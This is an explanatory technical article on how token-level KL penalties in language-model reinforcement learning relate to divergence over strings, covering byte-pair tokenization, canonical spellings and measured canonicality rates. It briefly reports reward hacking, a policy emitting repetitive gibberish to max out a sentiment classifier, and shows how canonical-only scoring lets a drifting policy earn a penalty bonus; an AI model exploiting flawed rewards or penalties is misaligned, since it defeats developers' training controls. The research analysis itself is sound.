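# Token-level KL penalties and model behaviour over strings

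## What is a KL penalty, and why can one text be tokenized in many ways?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as the model drifts from a fixed earlier version of itself. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Many other ways of restraining a model during this stage have fallen out of use, but Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty as the one most implementations still use as of 2026.

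Training code computes the KL penalty on tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. People read the text, which can usually be split into tokens in many different ways. A measure of how much a model has changed over tokens is therefore not automatically a measure of how much its writing has changed.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, or single characters or bytes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and to the text ending there. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

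The probability of a whole token sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, then " cat" a probability of 0.05, and then stops with probability 0.1, the sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001. In general, for a response $y = y_1 \dots y_T$ to a prompt $x$, where the last item $y_T$ marks the end,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

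Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, since products of thousands of small numbers quickly become too small for a computer to store.

### Byte-pair encoding on one short word

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. The most common way to build one is byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split rare words into reusable pieces. Many later models use it, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

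The method starts from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot here marks the end of each word. The first four merges are r + · → r·, l + o → lo, lo + w → low, and e + r· → er·.

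To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, goes through these stages:

| Stage | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Start | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| After merge 1 | l, o, w, e, r· |
| After merge 2 | lo, w, e, r· |
| After merge 3 | low, e, r· |
| After merge 4 | low, er· |

Each merge adds a symbol to the vocabulary and removes none. The example starts with eleven symbols (ten letters and the marker) and ends with fifteen, and "l", "o", "w" and "lo" are all still there after "low" is added. The first half of the word can therefore be spelled in three ways (low; lo + w; l + o + w), and so can the second half (er·; e + r·; e + r + ·). This gives nine possible token sequences for one five-letter word, of which the tokenizer only ever produces one.

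Current tokenizers do the same thing on a larger scale. They usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and make many thousands of merges. Dong and Qin (2026) point out in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a single token for "The" but also has tokens for "T" and "he", so a model can write the word with one token or two. In GPT-2, "the" can likewise be written as token 1169 or as token 83 ("t") followed by token 258 ("he").

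### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

Encoding turns a string, which is a sequence of characters or bytes, into a sequence of tokens. Decoding turns a token sequence into a string by joining the pieces of text that its tokens stand for. Because the tokenizer follows fixed rules, encoding gives each string exactly one token sequence, called its canonical tokenization. Any other token sequence that decodes to the same string is a non-canonical tokenization of it.

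Different token sequences can decode to the same string, because decoding keeps the letters and discards the boundaries between tokens. Encoding a string and then decoding the result always returns the original string, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may not return the original sequence. For example, "T" + "he" decodes to "The", which encodes to a single token. Vieira and colleagues call a token sequence canonical if decoding and re-encoding it returns the same sequence.

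The order of the merges determines which tokenization is canonical, so the canonical one may not be the most sensible or the shortest. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing", which makes the more natural-looking "Th" + "ing" non-canonical. It splits the nonsense word "Thinging" into three tokens, although the vocabulary also allows a split into two, "Th" + "inging".

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that the number of ways to tokenize a text grows exponentially with its length. In the toy vocabulary above, ten words with nine tokenizations each allow about 3.5 billion token sequences. Models that work directly on single bytes or characters don't have this problem, because they can represent each string in only one way.

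All of this would be a curiosity if models only ever wrote canonical sequences. Developers do encode the training text with the tokenizer, so a model sees no non-canonical spelling of any training text before it starts to generate its own. But the formula that turns a network's outputs into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a value above zero at every step, and so every non-canonical sequence gets some probability as well. How much is a question for measurement, and the answer varies with the model and the text. For the definitions it is enough that the true probability of a string $s$ is a sum over all the token sequences that decode to it:

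$$P(s) = \sum_{y \,:\, \mathrm{decode}(y) = s} \pi(y).$$

People often estimate a string's probability using only its canonical tokenization. This omits the probability of its other tokenizations, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

### KL divergence

Take two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes. The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

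The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under $P$. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model can answer a question only with "yes" or "no". Before training it gives each answer half the time. After training it gives "yes" 80% of the time. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

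$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats}.$$

The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping the old and new distributions in this example gives 0.223 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often say "KL distance".

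The order that matters for the penalty puts the model in training first. The average then runs over what that model actually writes, and the cost is high where it often writes things that the earlier model hardly ever wrote. If the earlier model had answered "yes" only 1% of the time and the new one does so half the time, the divergence is 1.61 nats, more than eight times the figure above. (The names for this order are a mess. Lambert calls it the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, calls it the forward KL.)

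### The penalized objective

In reinforcement learning the model in training is the policy, written $\pi$. The fixed model that it must stay near is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. For a reward $r(x, y)$, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

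averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward, and at $\beta = 0$ only the reward counts.

If there are no limits on what the policy can represent, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the yes/no example, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, the best policy gives "yes" a probability of 80% when $\beta$ is about 0.72, as in the example above, and 99.3% when $\beta$ is 0.2. A real network trained for a limited time only approximates this solution, but a smaller coefficient still allows it to move further from the reference model.

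Ziegler and colleagues used this objective to fine-tune pretrained language models from human judgments. In some runs they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence. For continuing a story in a positive tone, the target was 10 nats over continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, continuations sampled from the policy are on average (geometric mean) about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

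Their paper also describes training a policy without the penalty, using a classifier trained to detect positive reviews as the reward. The policy learned to continue very different story openings with the same string of nonsense, an exclamation mark followed by words such as "These" and "easily" over and over, which scored 99.97% positive. With a bonus for varied output, the text was still gibberish.

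The penalty helps keep the text fluent. The reference model has learned from a great deal of human writing and gives gibberish a very low probability, so gibberish is penalized heavily. The penalty also limits how much the policy can exploit a flawed reward. A learned reward is reliable only on text like its training data, so Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use the penalty partly to keep the policy's summaries from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. They add that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

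Neither job ensures that the model behaves well. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. Human labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the policy learned to produce readable text of that kind from any prompt, however innocent.

Rewards come from two main sources. In training on human preferences, people choose between responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score. In training on checkable answers, the reward depends on whether the response passes a check, such as having the correct final answer or code that passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this second approach as the dominant one for reasoning models and agents.

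The same penalty appears in both. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that, when its open model was trained on checkable answers, lower values of $\beta$ led to more divergence, which typically went with lower average scores across a wider set of benchmarks. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a further reason to keep the penalty. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the reward alone cannot separate a policy that always repeats one correct answer from a policy that gives many. The penalty separates them by favouring the policy closer to the reference model. Dymetman also notes that some recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning, and one might expect it to matter less with checkable answers because an answer key is harder to fool than a classifier.

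### Where tokens and text come apart

The objective above compares distributions over responses, and in practice a response is a token sequence. Since its probability is a product over steps, the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference model is a sum with one term per token. Training code can therefore spread the penalty over the tokens of a response, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. (Systems differ in how they estimate the penalty from samples, and the differences turn out to matter.)

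The reward is based on text, while the KL penalty is computed over tokens. A program that checks a mathematical answer reads the decoded text. A learned reward model takes tokens as input, but it is trained on human choices between texts. The user of the finished model also sees text. If a policy shifts probability from "The" to "T" + "he", the penalty changes even though the reader sees the same text.

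There are therefore two divergences between the same two models. The token-sequence KL compares their distributions over whole token sequences. The string KL compares their distributions over strings, where the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. Developers penalize an estimate of the token-sequence KL, but they want to limit how much the distribution over strings changes. The question is when a small token-sequence KL guarantees a small string KL, and whether that guarantee still holds for the quantities that training systems actually compute.

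## Does a small divergence over tokens guarantee a small divergence over strings?

A small divergence over tokens guarantees a small divergence over strings if it is the full token-sequence KL. This KL is never smaller than the string KL, so a policy within 0.1 nats of its reference model over token sequences is also within 0.1 nats over strings. Some programs compute a similar-looking number by scoring each sampled text only on its canonical tokenization. That number gives no such guarantee, because it can be small, or even negative, after a large change in what the policy writes.

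### Splitting the divergence into text and spelling

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of a string as the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. The argument starts from this definition. $P(s)$ is the probability of the string $s$ under the policy, and $P_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is its probability under the reference model. The prompt is fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it.

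A sampled response settles both which text the reader gets and which tokens spell it. For a token sequence $y$ that decodes to $s$, the probability therefore factors as

$$\pi(y) = P(s)\,\pi(y \mid s),$$

where $\pi(y \mid s)$ is the share of the string's probability that falls on the spelling $y$. If a policy writes "The" with probability 0.2, made up of 0.19 for the single token and 0.01 for "T" + "he", the shares are 95% and 5%. The reference model's probabilities factor in the same way, so the logarithm of the ratio between the models splits in two:

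$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log\frac{P(s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(s)} + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}.$$

Averaging both sides over responses sampled from the policy gives the central result:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

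The left side is the token-sequence KL. On the right are the string KL and a spelling term, which measures how differently the two models spell the same text, averaged over the texts that the policy writes. This is the chain rule for KL divergence applied to a pair of variables, the string and its spelling. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, state the rule for any such pair: compare the two distributions on one variable, then on the other variable given the first, and add. (They state it for finite sets, which covers any model with a cap on the length of its responses.)

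The spelling term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the token-sequence KL is at least as large as the string KL. The two are equal only when, for each string the policy writes, both models divide the string's probability among its spellings in the same proportions.

By the data processing inequality, applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Decoding is one such procedure, which discards the token boundaries and any evidence they gave about which model produced the response. The inequality also applies to any later processing of the text. If a grading program reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over final answers is at most the string KL, which is at most the token-sequence KL.

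The same inequality holds for the KL in the other direction, with the reference model first, although the size of the spelling term can then be very different.

### What the guarantee requires

Both models must start from the same prompt, and both outputs must go through the same decoder. The divergence must also cover the whole response. Training code works position by position, so it matters that the chain rule can also split the token-sequence KL by position:

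$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$, and each term in the sum is a per-step KL averaged over the prefixes the policy might write. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derives this sum for both directions of KL. It treats the end-of-text marker as one more token, so the sum includes any difference in when the two models stop.

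The bound on the string KL is the sum of the per-token values, so even a small average of 0.005 nats per token gives a bound of 5 nats over 1,000 tokens.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the chain rule also requires the beginnings to be sampled from the model that comes first in the KL, which for the usual penalty is the policy. Suppose the policy opens half of its responses with "Sure" and the reference model opens one in a thousand that way. Suppose also that the two models differ by 5 nats over the rest of a response that begins with "Sure", and not at all over the rest of any other response. The positions after the opening contribute 2.5 nats to the sum if beginnings are sampled from the policy, but only 0.005 nats if they are sampled from the reference model, so the second sum misses nearly all of the difference after the opening.

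The divergence, as Arnon and colleagues define it, is also infinite whenever the policy can produce something to which the reference model gives zero probability. This doesn't usually happen, because ordinary networks give every token some probability. But if the reference model were modified to produce only canonical sequences, any policy that could write a non-canonical one would have an infinite token-sequence KL, even if both models had the same distribution over strings. The upper bound would still hold, but it would place no limit on the divergence over strings.

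### The penalty also charges for spelling

A small token-sequence KL implies a small string KL, but as that extreme case shows, a large token-sequence KL does not imply a large string KL. Some or all of the divergence may come from how the two models tokenize the same strings.

Suppose two models always write the single word "The". The reference model writes it as the tokens "T" + "he" 1% of the time, and the policy writes it that way half the time. The string KL is zero because the text never changes. The token-sequence KL is 1.61 nats, the same as in the earlier example where "yes" went from 1% of answers to half. At a given $\beta$, the penalty is therefore the same in both cases, even though readers could see only the change in the earlier example.

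In theory, the best policy under the penalized objective reweights the reference model's responses by their reward alone. If the reward depends only on the text, every spelling of a string in tokens gets the same weight, so each spelling keeps the share of the string's probability it had in the reference model. The spelling term is therefore zero at the exact optimum, and the token-sequence KL equals the string KL.

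Real training may depart from this. A learned reward model takes tokens as input, so it could score two tokenizations of the same text differently. A training step also uses only the tokenization that the policy sampled, and it need not make the text's other tokenizations more likely by the same factor.

### Scoring only the canonical tokenization

Calculating the string KL would require summing the probability of each sampled text over all its tokenizations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing this total is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) argues for estimating the total from samples, but the usual shortcut is to score only the canonical tokenization.

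A training system can take this shortcut by accident. Dong and Qin note that when a trainer receives only the decoded text and re-encodes it, it scores tokens that the policy may not have sampled. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives the example of "having", which a policy samples as "h" + "aving" and re-encoding can turn into "hav" + "ing".

Write $c(s)$ for the canonical tokenization of $s$. The canonical-only score is the average log-ratio between the models on canonical tokenizations, taken over texts sampled from the policy:

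$$S = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[\log\frac{\pi(c(s))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c(s))}\right].$$

Let $\kappa(s)$ be the policy's canonical share, meaning the fraction of the string's probability that lies on its canonical tokenization, and let $\kappa_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the same fraction for the reference model. Then $\pi(c(s)) = P(s)\,\kappa(s)$, and likewise for the reference model, so

$$S = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[\log\frac{\kappa(s)}{\kappa_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right].$$

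The extra term closely resembles the spelling term, but it is not a KL divergence and can have either sign. The spelling term weights each spelling by how often the policy uses it, whereas the canonical-only score treats every sample of a string as if the policy had spelled it canonically.

If the policy moves towards non-canonical spellings, the score is lower than the string KL, because the policy's canonical share falls below the reference model's and the logarithm is negative. The score is higher than the string KL if the policy moves towards canonical spellings. For example, if the reference model spells each of its texts canonically 90% of the time, and the policy writes the same texts with the same frequencies but always canonically, the score is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$ nats even though the string KL is zero.

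Because a canonical share can't exceed one, the score overstates the string KL by at most the average of $-\log \kappa_{\text{ref}}(s)$, which depends on the fixed reference model and on which texts the policy writes. It understates the string KL by at most the average of $-\log \kappa(s)$, which depends on how the policy tokenizes those texts and can grow without limit as its canonical share falls toward zero. If the policy's canonical share is at least 0.99 for every text it writes, the score understates the string KL by no more than about 0.01 nats.

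So the shortcut works well for a policy that rarely departs from canonical spelling, and there is some evidence that language models are like this. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) finds that ignoring the other tokenizations changes a text's log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases. But 0.5% of a log-likelihood of 400 nats is 2 nats, which would matter in a penalty unless the reference model had a similar gap to offset it. The formula also requires the trained policy's shares on its own samples, which measurements of other models on existing datasets don't provide.

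### An example where the score is negative

Suppose there are only two possible strings, A and B. A has only its canonical tokenization, while B also has a non-canonical one. The reference model nearly always writes A. The policy writes B half the time, and when it does, it almost always uses the non-canonical tokenization.

| Token sequence | Reference model | Policy | Contribution to the token-sequence KL |
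|---|---|---|---|
| A, canonical | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ −0.34 |
| B, canonical | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| B, non-canonical | 0.0001 | 0.4901 | 0.4901 ln(0.4901/0.0001) ≈ 4.16 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3.82 |

Over strings, the probability of B has gone from 0.01 to 0.5. The string KL is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx -0.34 + 1.96 \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

The token-sequence KL of 3.82 nats is well above this, as the inequality requires. The difference should equal the spelling term. Both models spell A in the only way possible, so A adds nothing. For B, the reference model's canonical share is 0.0099/0.01 = 0.99, and the policy's is 0.0099/0.5 = 0.0198. The divergence between the two models' spellings of B is

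$$0.0198\ln\frac{0.0198}{0.99} + 0.9802\ln\frac{0.9802}{0.01} \approx -0.08 + 4.49 \approx 4.42 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy writes B half the time, so the spelling term is half of this, or 2.21 nats. The token-sequence KL is therefore 1.61 + 2.21 = 3.82 nats, and more than half of it comes from the spelling term.

With the reference model as the first argument of the KL, the string KL is 0.64 nats and the token-sequence KL is 0.68, so the inequality holds again. The spelling term falls from 2.21 nats to 0.04 because the average is now over samples from the reference model, which rarely produces B.

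Now for the canonical-only score. When the policy writes A, the log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.99). When it writes B, with either spelling, the program looks up the canonical tokenization of B, which has a probability of 0.0099 under both models, and records a log-ratio of zero. The score is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.0099}{0.0099} \approx -0.34 \text{ nats}.$$

The formula with canonical shares gives the same figure. The correction is 0.5 ln(0.0198/0.99) ≈ −1.96, and 1.61 − 1.96 ≈ −0.34 after rounding. A policy that has raised the probability of B fifty-fold therefore gets a lower score than an unchanged policy. A system that used this score as its penalty would subtract $\beta$ times a negative number, giving the policy a small bonus.

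Unbiased estimates of the KL can also come out negative, so a negative reading alone is not a sign of this problem. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that the average log-ratio over a limited number of samples can fall below zero although the true KL never does. In the example, a sample of A gives −0.68 and a sample of B with the non-canonical spelling gives 8.50, so a small batch containing only A would have a negative average. If the program scores the tokens that the policy sampled, the estimator is unbiased, and the average settles at 3.82 with more samples. With canonical-only scoring, a sample of A still gives −0.68 but a sample of B gives zero, so the average settles at −0.34 and can never be positive.

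This is possible because canonical tokenizations alone do not carry all of a model's probability. In their work on canonical byte-pair encodings, Vieira and colleagues point out that the probabilities of canonical tokenizations can add up to less than one over all strings, so they do not form a proper distribution. Here they add up to 0.9999 for the reference model and 0.51 for the policy. The rule that a KL divergence is never negative applies to distributions that each add up to one.

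### Closer over tokens, but not always over strings

The gap between the two divergences also appears in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), a study of what customers pay for text priced per token. In one of its examples, an open Qwen model produced the same German sentence twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, which would make the second copy 7.7% more expensive. The proposed remedy is to let the model generate only canonical sequences. At each step, the sampler removes every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

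Chatzi and colleagues prove that this sampling method brings the model closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution over token sequences that it saw in training. The training distribution is the first argument of this divergence, so the average is over training sequences, all of which are canonical. Rescaling can only raise the probabilities of the tokens that remain. They also show that, with the common tokenizers, a sequence with a non-canonical beginning can never become canonical, so the sampler never removes a token that a canonical sequence needs. Every canonical sequence is therefore at least as probable as before, and the divergence cannot rise.

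The divergence falls strictly only if, after some prefix, the model gives probability both to a non-canonical continuation and to a canonical one that has positive probability in training. The model must also give some probability to everything that can occur in training, or the divergence would be infinite.

Vieira and colleagues independently proved the same result. They also analyse a second method, which discards every non-canonical response and samples again. This reduces the divergence by exactly $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the canonicality rate, the probability that a whole sampled sequence is canonical.

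Chatzi and colleagues warn that the restriction may not reduce the divergence over strings. After the restriction, each string has only one possible tokenization, so the divergence over strings equals the divergence over tokens. Before the restriction, the model may spread a string's probability over several tokenizations, and its divergence over strings may already be smaller than its divergence over tokens. The restriction may therefore lower the divergence over tokens but raise the divergence over strings.

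The divergence over tokens can be larger than the divergence over strings. Suppose the training text consists of A and B, half each. A model writes A with probability 0.5, B canonically with probability 0.25, and B non-canonically with probability 0.25. Its divergence from the training text is zero over strings but 0.35 nats over tokens, entirely because it splits B's probability between two tokenizations.

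Discarding the non-canonical responses leaves A with a probability of 2/3 and B with 1/3. The divergence over tokens falls to 0.06 nats, just as the theorem promises, but the divergence over strings rises from zero to 0.06 nats, and the model now writes A twice as often as B. (Removing tokens step by step gives the same numbers if the non-canonical spelling of B becomes recognizable at the step where A and B part.)

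The theorem guarantees nothing about the text itself, so Chatzi and colleagues compared the outputs directly. Two open models did about as well with the restriction as without it on German translation, spell checking, rephrasing and school mathematics, though in most cases they did very slightly worse.

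## How much probability do models give to non-canonical tokenizations?

Language models give almost no probability to non-canonical tokenizations of a common word, but these small probabilities add up over a long text. Researchers scoring existing text have found that including non-canonical tokenizations changes its log-likelihood by at most 2%, and often by much less. When they sample new text from a model, many outputs, more than half in some settings, are non-canonical in at least one place.

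These results look contradictory, but they measure closely related quantities. Scoring a text estimates its canonical share $\kappa(s)$, and sampling estimates the model's canonicality rate $Z$. A model writes the string $s$ with probability $P(s)$, and when it does, it uses the canonical spelling a fraction $\kappa(s)$ of the time, so

$$Z = \sum_s P(s)\,\kappa(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[\kappa(s)].$$

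The canonicality rate is the canonical share averaged over texts the model itself writes. Any disagreement between the two kinds of study must therefore come from the different texts they use or the different scales on which they report the same gap.

### Scoring existing text

A text of ordinary length has too many tokenizations for anyone to add up all their probabilities. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that its own abstract has more than $10^{267}$ under Llama 2's vocabulary. Researchers instead estimate the total by importance sampling. They draw some tokenizations of the text from a convenient distribution, divide each one's probability under the language model by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

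*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* first examined this question in 2021, using models that are now mainly of historical interest. Cao and Rimell trained an English and a German model on canonically tokenized news, then sampled 128 tokenizations of each test document. On English news from outside the training set, counting the extra tokenizations lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) from 22.62 to 22.56. On scientific abstracts, which differ greatly from news, it fell from 179.2 to 175.9, or 1.9%. That is about 0.019 nats per word, or nearly 3 nats for a 150-word abstract.

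Chirkova and colleagues extended the measurement to GPT-2 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. Their program goes through a text roughly one word at a time. It lists up to 128 tokenizations of the word, scores each with the language model, picks one in proportion to its score, and moves on. They did this 30 times per text, for texts of 800 tokens. Some of the results:

| Model and text | Change in log-likelihood | Words sampled with a non-canonical spelling |
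|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| BLOOM, White House speeches | 0.23% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, news | 0.30% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| BLOOM, Python code | 0.56% | 1.3% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.56% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2, White House speeches | 1.99% | 1.5% |

The paper's summary that the change is "no larger than 0.5% in most cases" is slightly too strong, since the change is below 0.5% in only eight of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

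Long and rare words account for much of the gap. GPT-2's probability of using the canonical tokenization was above 99.9% for 90% of the words in the Wikipedia articles, but below 50% for 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

A 0.45% change adds up to many bits over a long text. On Wikipedia the gap was 0.005 bits per character. At about four characters per token, an 800-token text has 3,200 characters, so its total gap is about 16 bits, or 11 nats. With that gap, the canonical tokenization holds only about one part in 65,000 of the text's probability. The last column of the table is consistent with this. A text of that length has perhaps 600 words, and 0.9% of 600 is five or six words with a non-canonical spelling, so a sample with none would be unusual. For BLOOM on French text, the same calculation gives a canonical share of about one sixth.

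Models give nearly all the probability of most words, and of many short sentences, to the canonical tokenization. This can be far from true for a page of text, even when including the non-canonical tokenizations changes the log-likelihood by less than half a percent.

### Is the canonical tokenization the likeliest one?

The canonical tokenization is usually the most probable one, at least for short strings. Geh and colleagues wrote a program to search for any tokenization more probable than the canonical one. They ran it on a sentence about tokenizers, starting with a few words and adding more, with a limit of one hour per search. It never found a more probable tokenization for any of the three models they tried. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary, and the canonical one has nearly all the probability.

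The canonical tokenization is sometimes not the most likely one, mostly when the tokenizer splits a word in an odd place. Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless" so that the last two pieces are "uel" and "ess". The model gives that tokenization 47% of the word's probability and gives "tongue" + "less" 52%. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization gets 0.04% and a single alternative gets 99.5%. Vieira and colleagues found a similar case in a standard Wikipedia dataset, which has unusual spacing around punctuation. GPT-2 gave the canonical tokenization of a passage about an English actor only 2.7% of the probability, and at least three other tokenizations were more likely.

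Even when the canonical tokenization is the most probable, the remaining probability is spread unevenly over the enormous number of alternatives. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found that in Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, a huge portion of this remainder lies on near-copies of the canonical sequence, such as those with one token split in two. A program can list all of these near-copies with little computation.

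Pohl and colleagues checked importance sampling against the summed probabilities of distinct tokenizations, which can never exceed the true total. In every combination of model and dataset, the importance-sampling estimate fell below this lower bound for more than half of the texts, and for as many as 83% in the worst cases. Published gaps between canonical and total probability may therefore be too small. The criticism probably applies less to Chirkova and colleagues, whose program works on a whole word at a time, while the one Pohl and colleagues tested looks only one token ahead. Chirkova and colleagues also checked their estimates against exact totals for short sentences and found them quite precise.

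Geh and colleagues tested whether non-canonical tokenizations contain useful information by having models answer multiple-choice questions with the answer that had the highest estimated total probability, instead of the highest canonical probability. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but only when they drew too few samples for the estimates to converge. With more samples, the estimates approach the canonical probabilities, so the improvement seems to come from giving non-canonical tokenizations more weight than their actual probability.

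Pohl and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared canonical scoring with scoring on the non-canonical tokenizations alone. Canonical scoring was the most accurate in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the non-canonical scores were still far from random. On one set of science questions, the largest Gemma 3 model answered 93% correctly with canonical scoring and 81% with the better of the two non-canonical methods. The model can evidently still interpret text with unusual tokens, so a policy that drifts into non-canonical tokenizations won't necessarily start writing nonsense.

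### Sampling new text

*FragToken* (2026), a paper on driving up the cost of running models, points out that nothing in ordinary generation enforces the tokenizer's merge rules. A model has only learned to follow them, and it sometimes fails to.

The work on canonical byte-pair encodings contains a measure of how often. Discarding every non-canonical response lowers a model's log-loss on canonically tokenized text by exactly $-\log Z$, whatever the text. For Llama-3.1-8B on newspaper sentences, Vieira and colleagues report a fall from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per string. The difference is 1.4 bits, and

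$$Z = 2^{-1.4} \approx 0.38.$$

So only about 38% of this model's unprompted samples are canonical from beginning to end. On Wikipedia text, the log-loss was much higher, at 248.2 bits, but it again fell by 1.4 bits, as the theory requires.

The same arithmetic gives about 57% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, 35% for the 1-billion-parameter one and 27% for the smallest GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is for samples of at most 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 tends to produce long text, and its rate keeps falling as the limit rises. The larger Llama does worse than the middle one, so increasing model size alone does not fix the problem.

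Vieira and colleagues also listed the non-canonical token pairs that each model produces most often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most common was two full-width spaces, a character used in Chinese and Japanese typesetting, which appeared about once per hundred samples. The second most common was "Rivers" + "ide" for "Riverside". They saw no clear pattern in the pairs. Together, the listed pairs occur fewer than two times per hundred samples, so if 62% of samples are non-canonical, nearly all of those must come from a very large number of other pairs that are each extremely rare.

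A model without a prompt can write anything, including code and lists of symbols in any language. Geh and colleagues found that a large majority of the non-canonical samples they examined were not English, and many were code or text in other scripts. Rates of non-canonical tokenizations are lower for ordinary tasks, but still not small.

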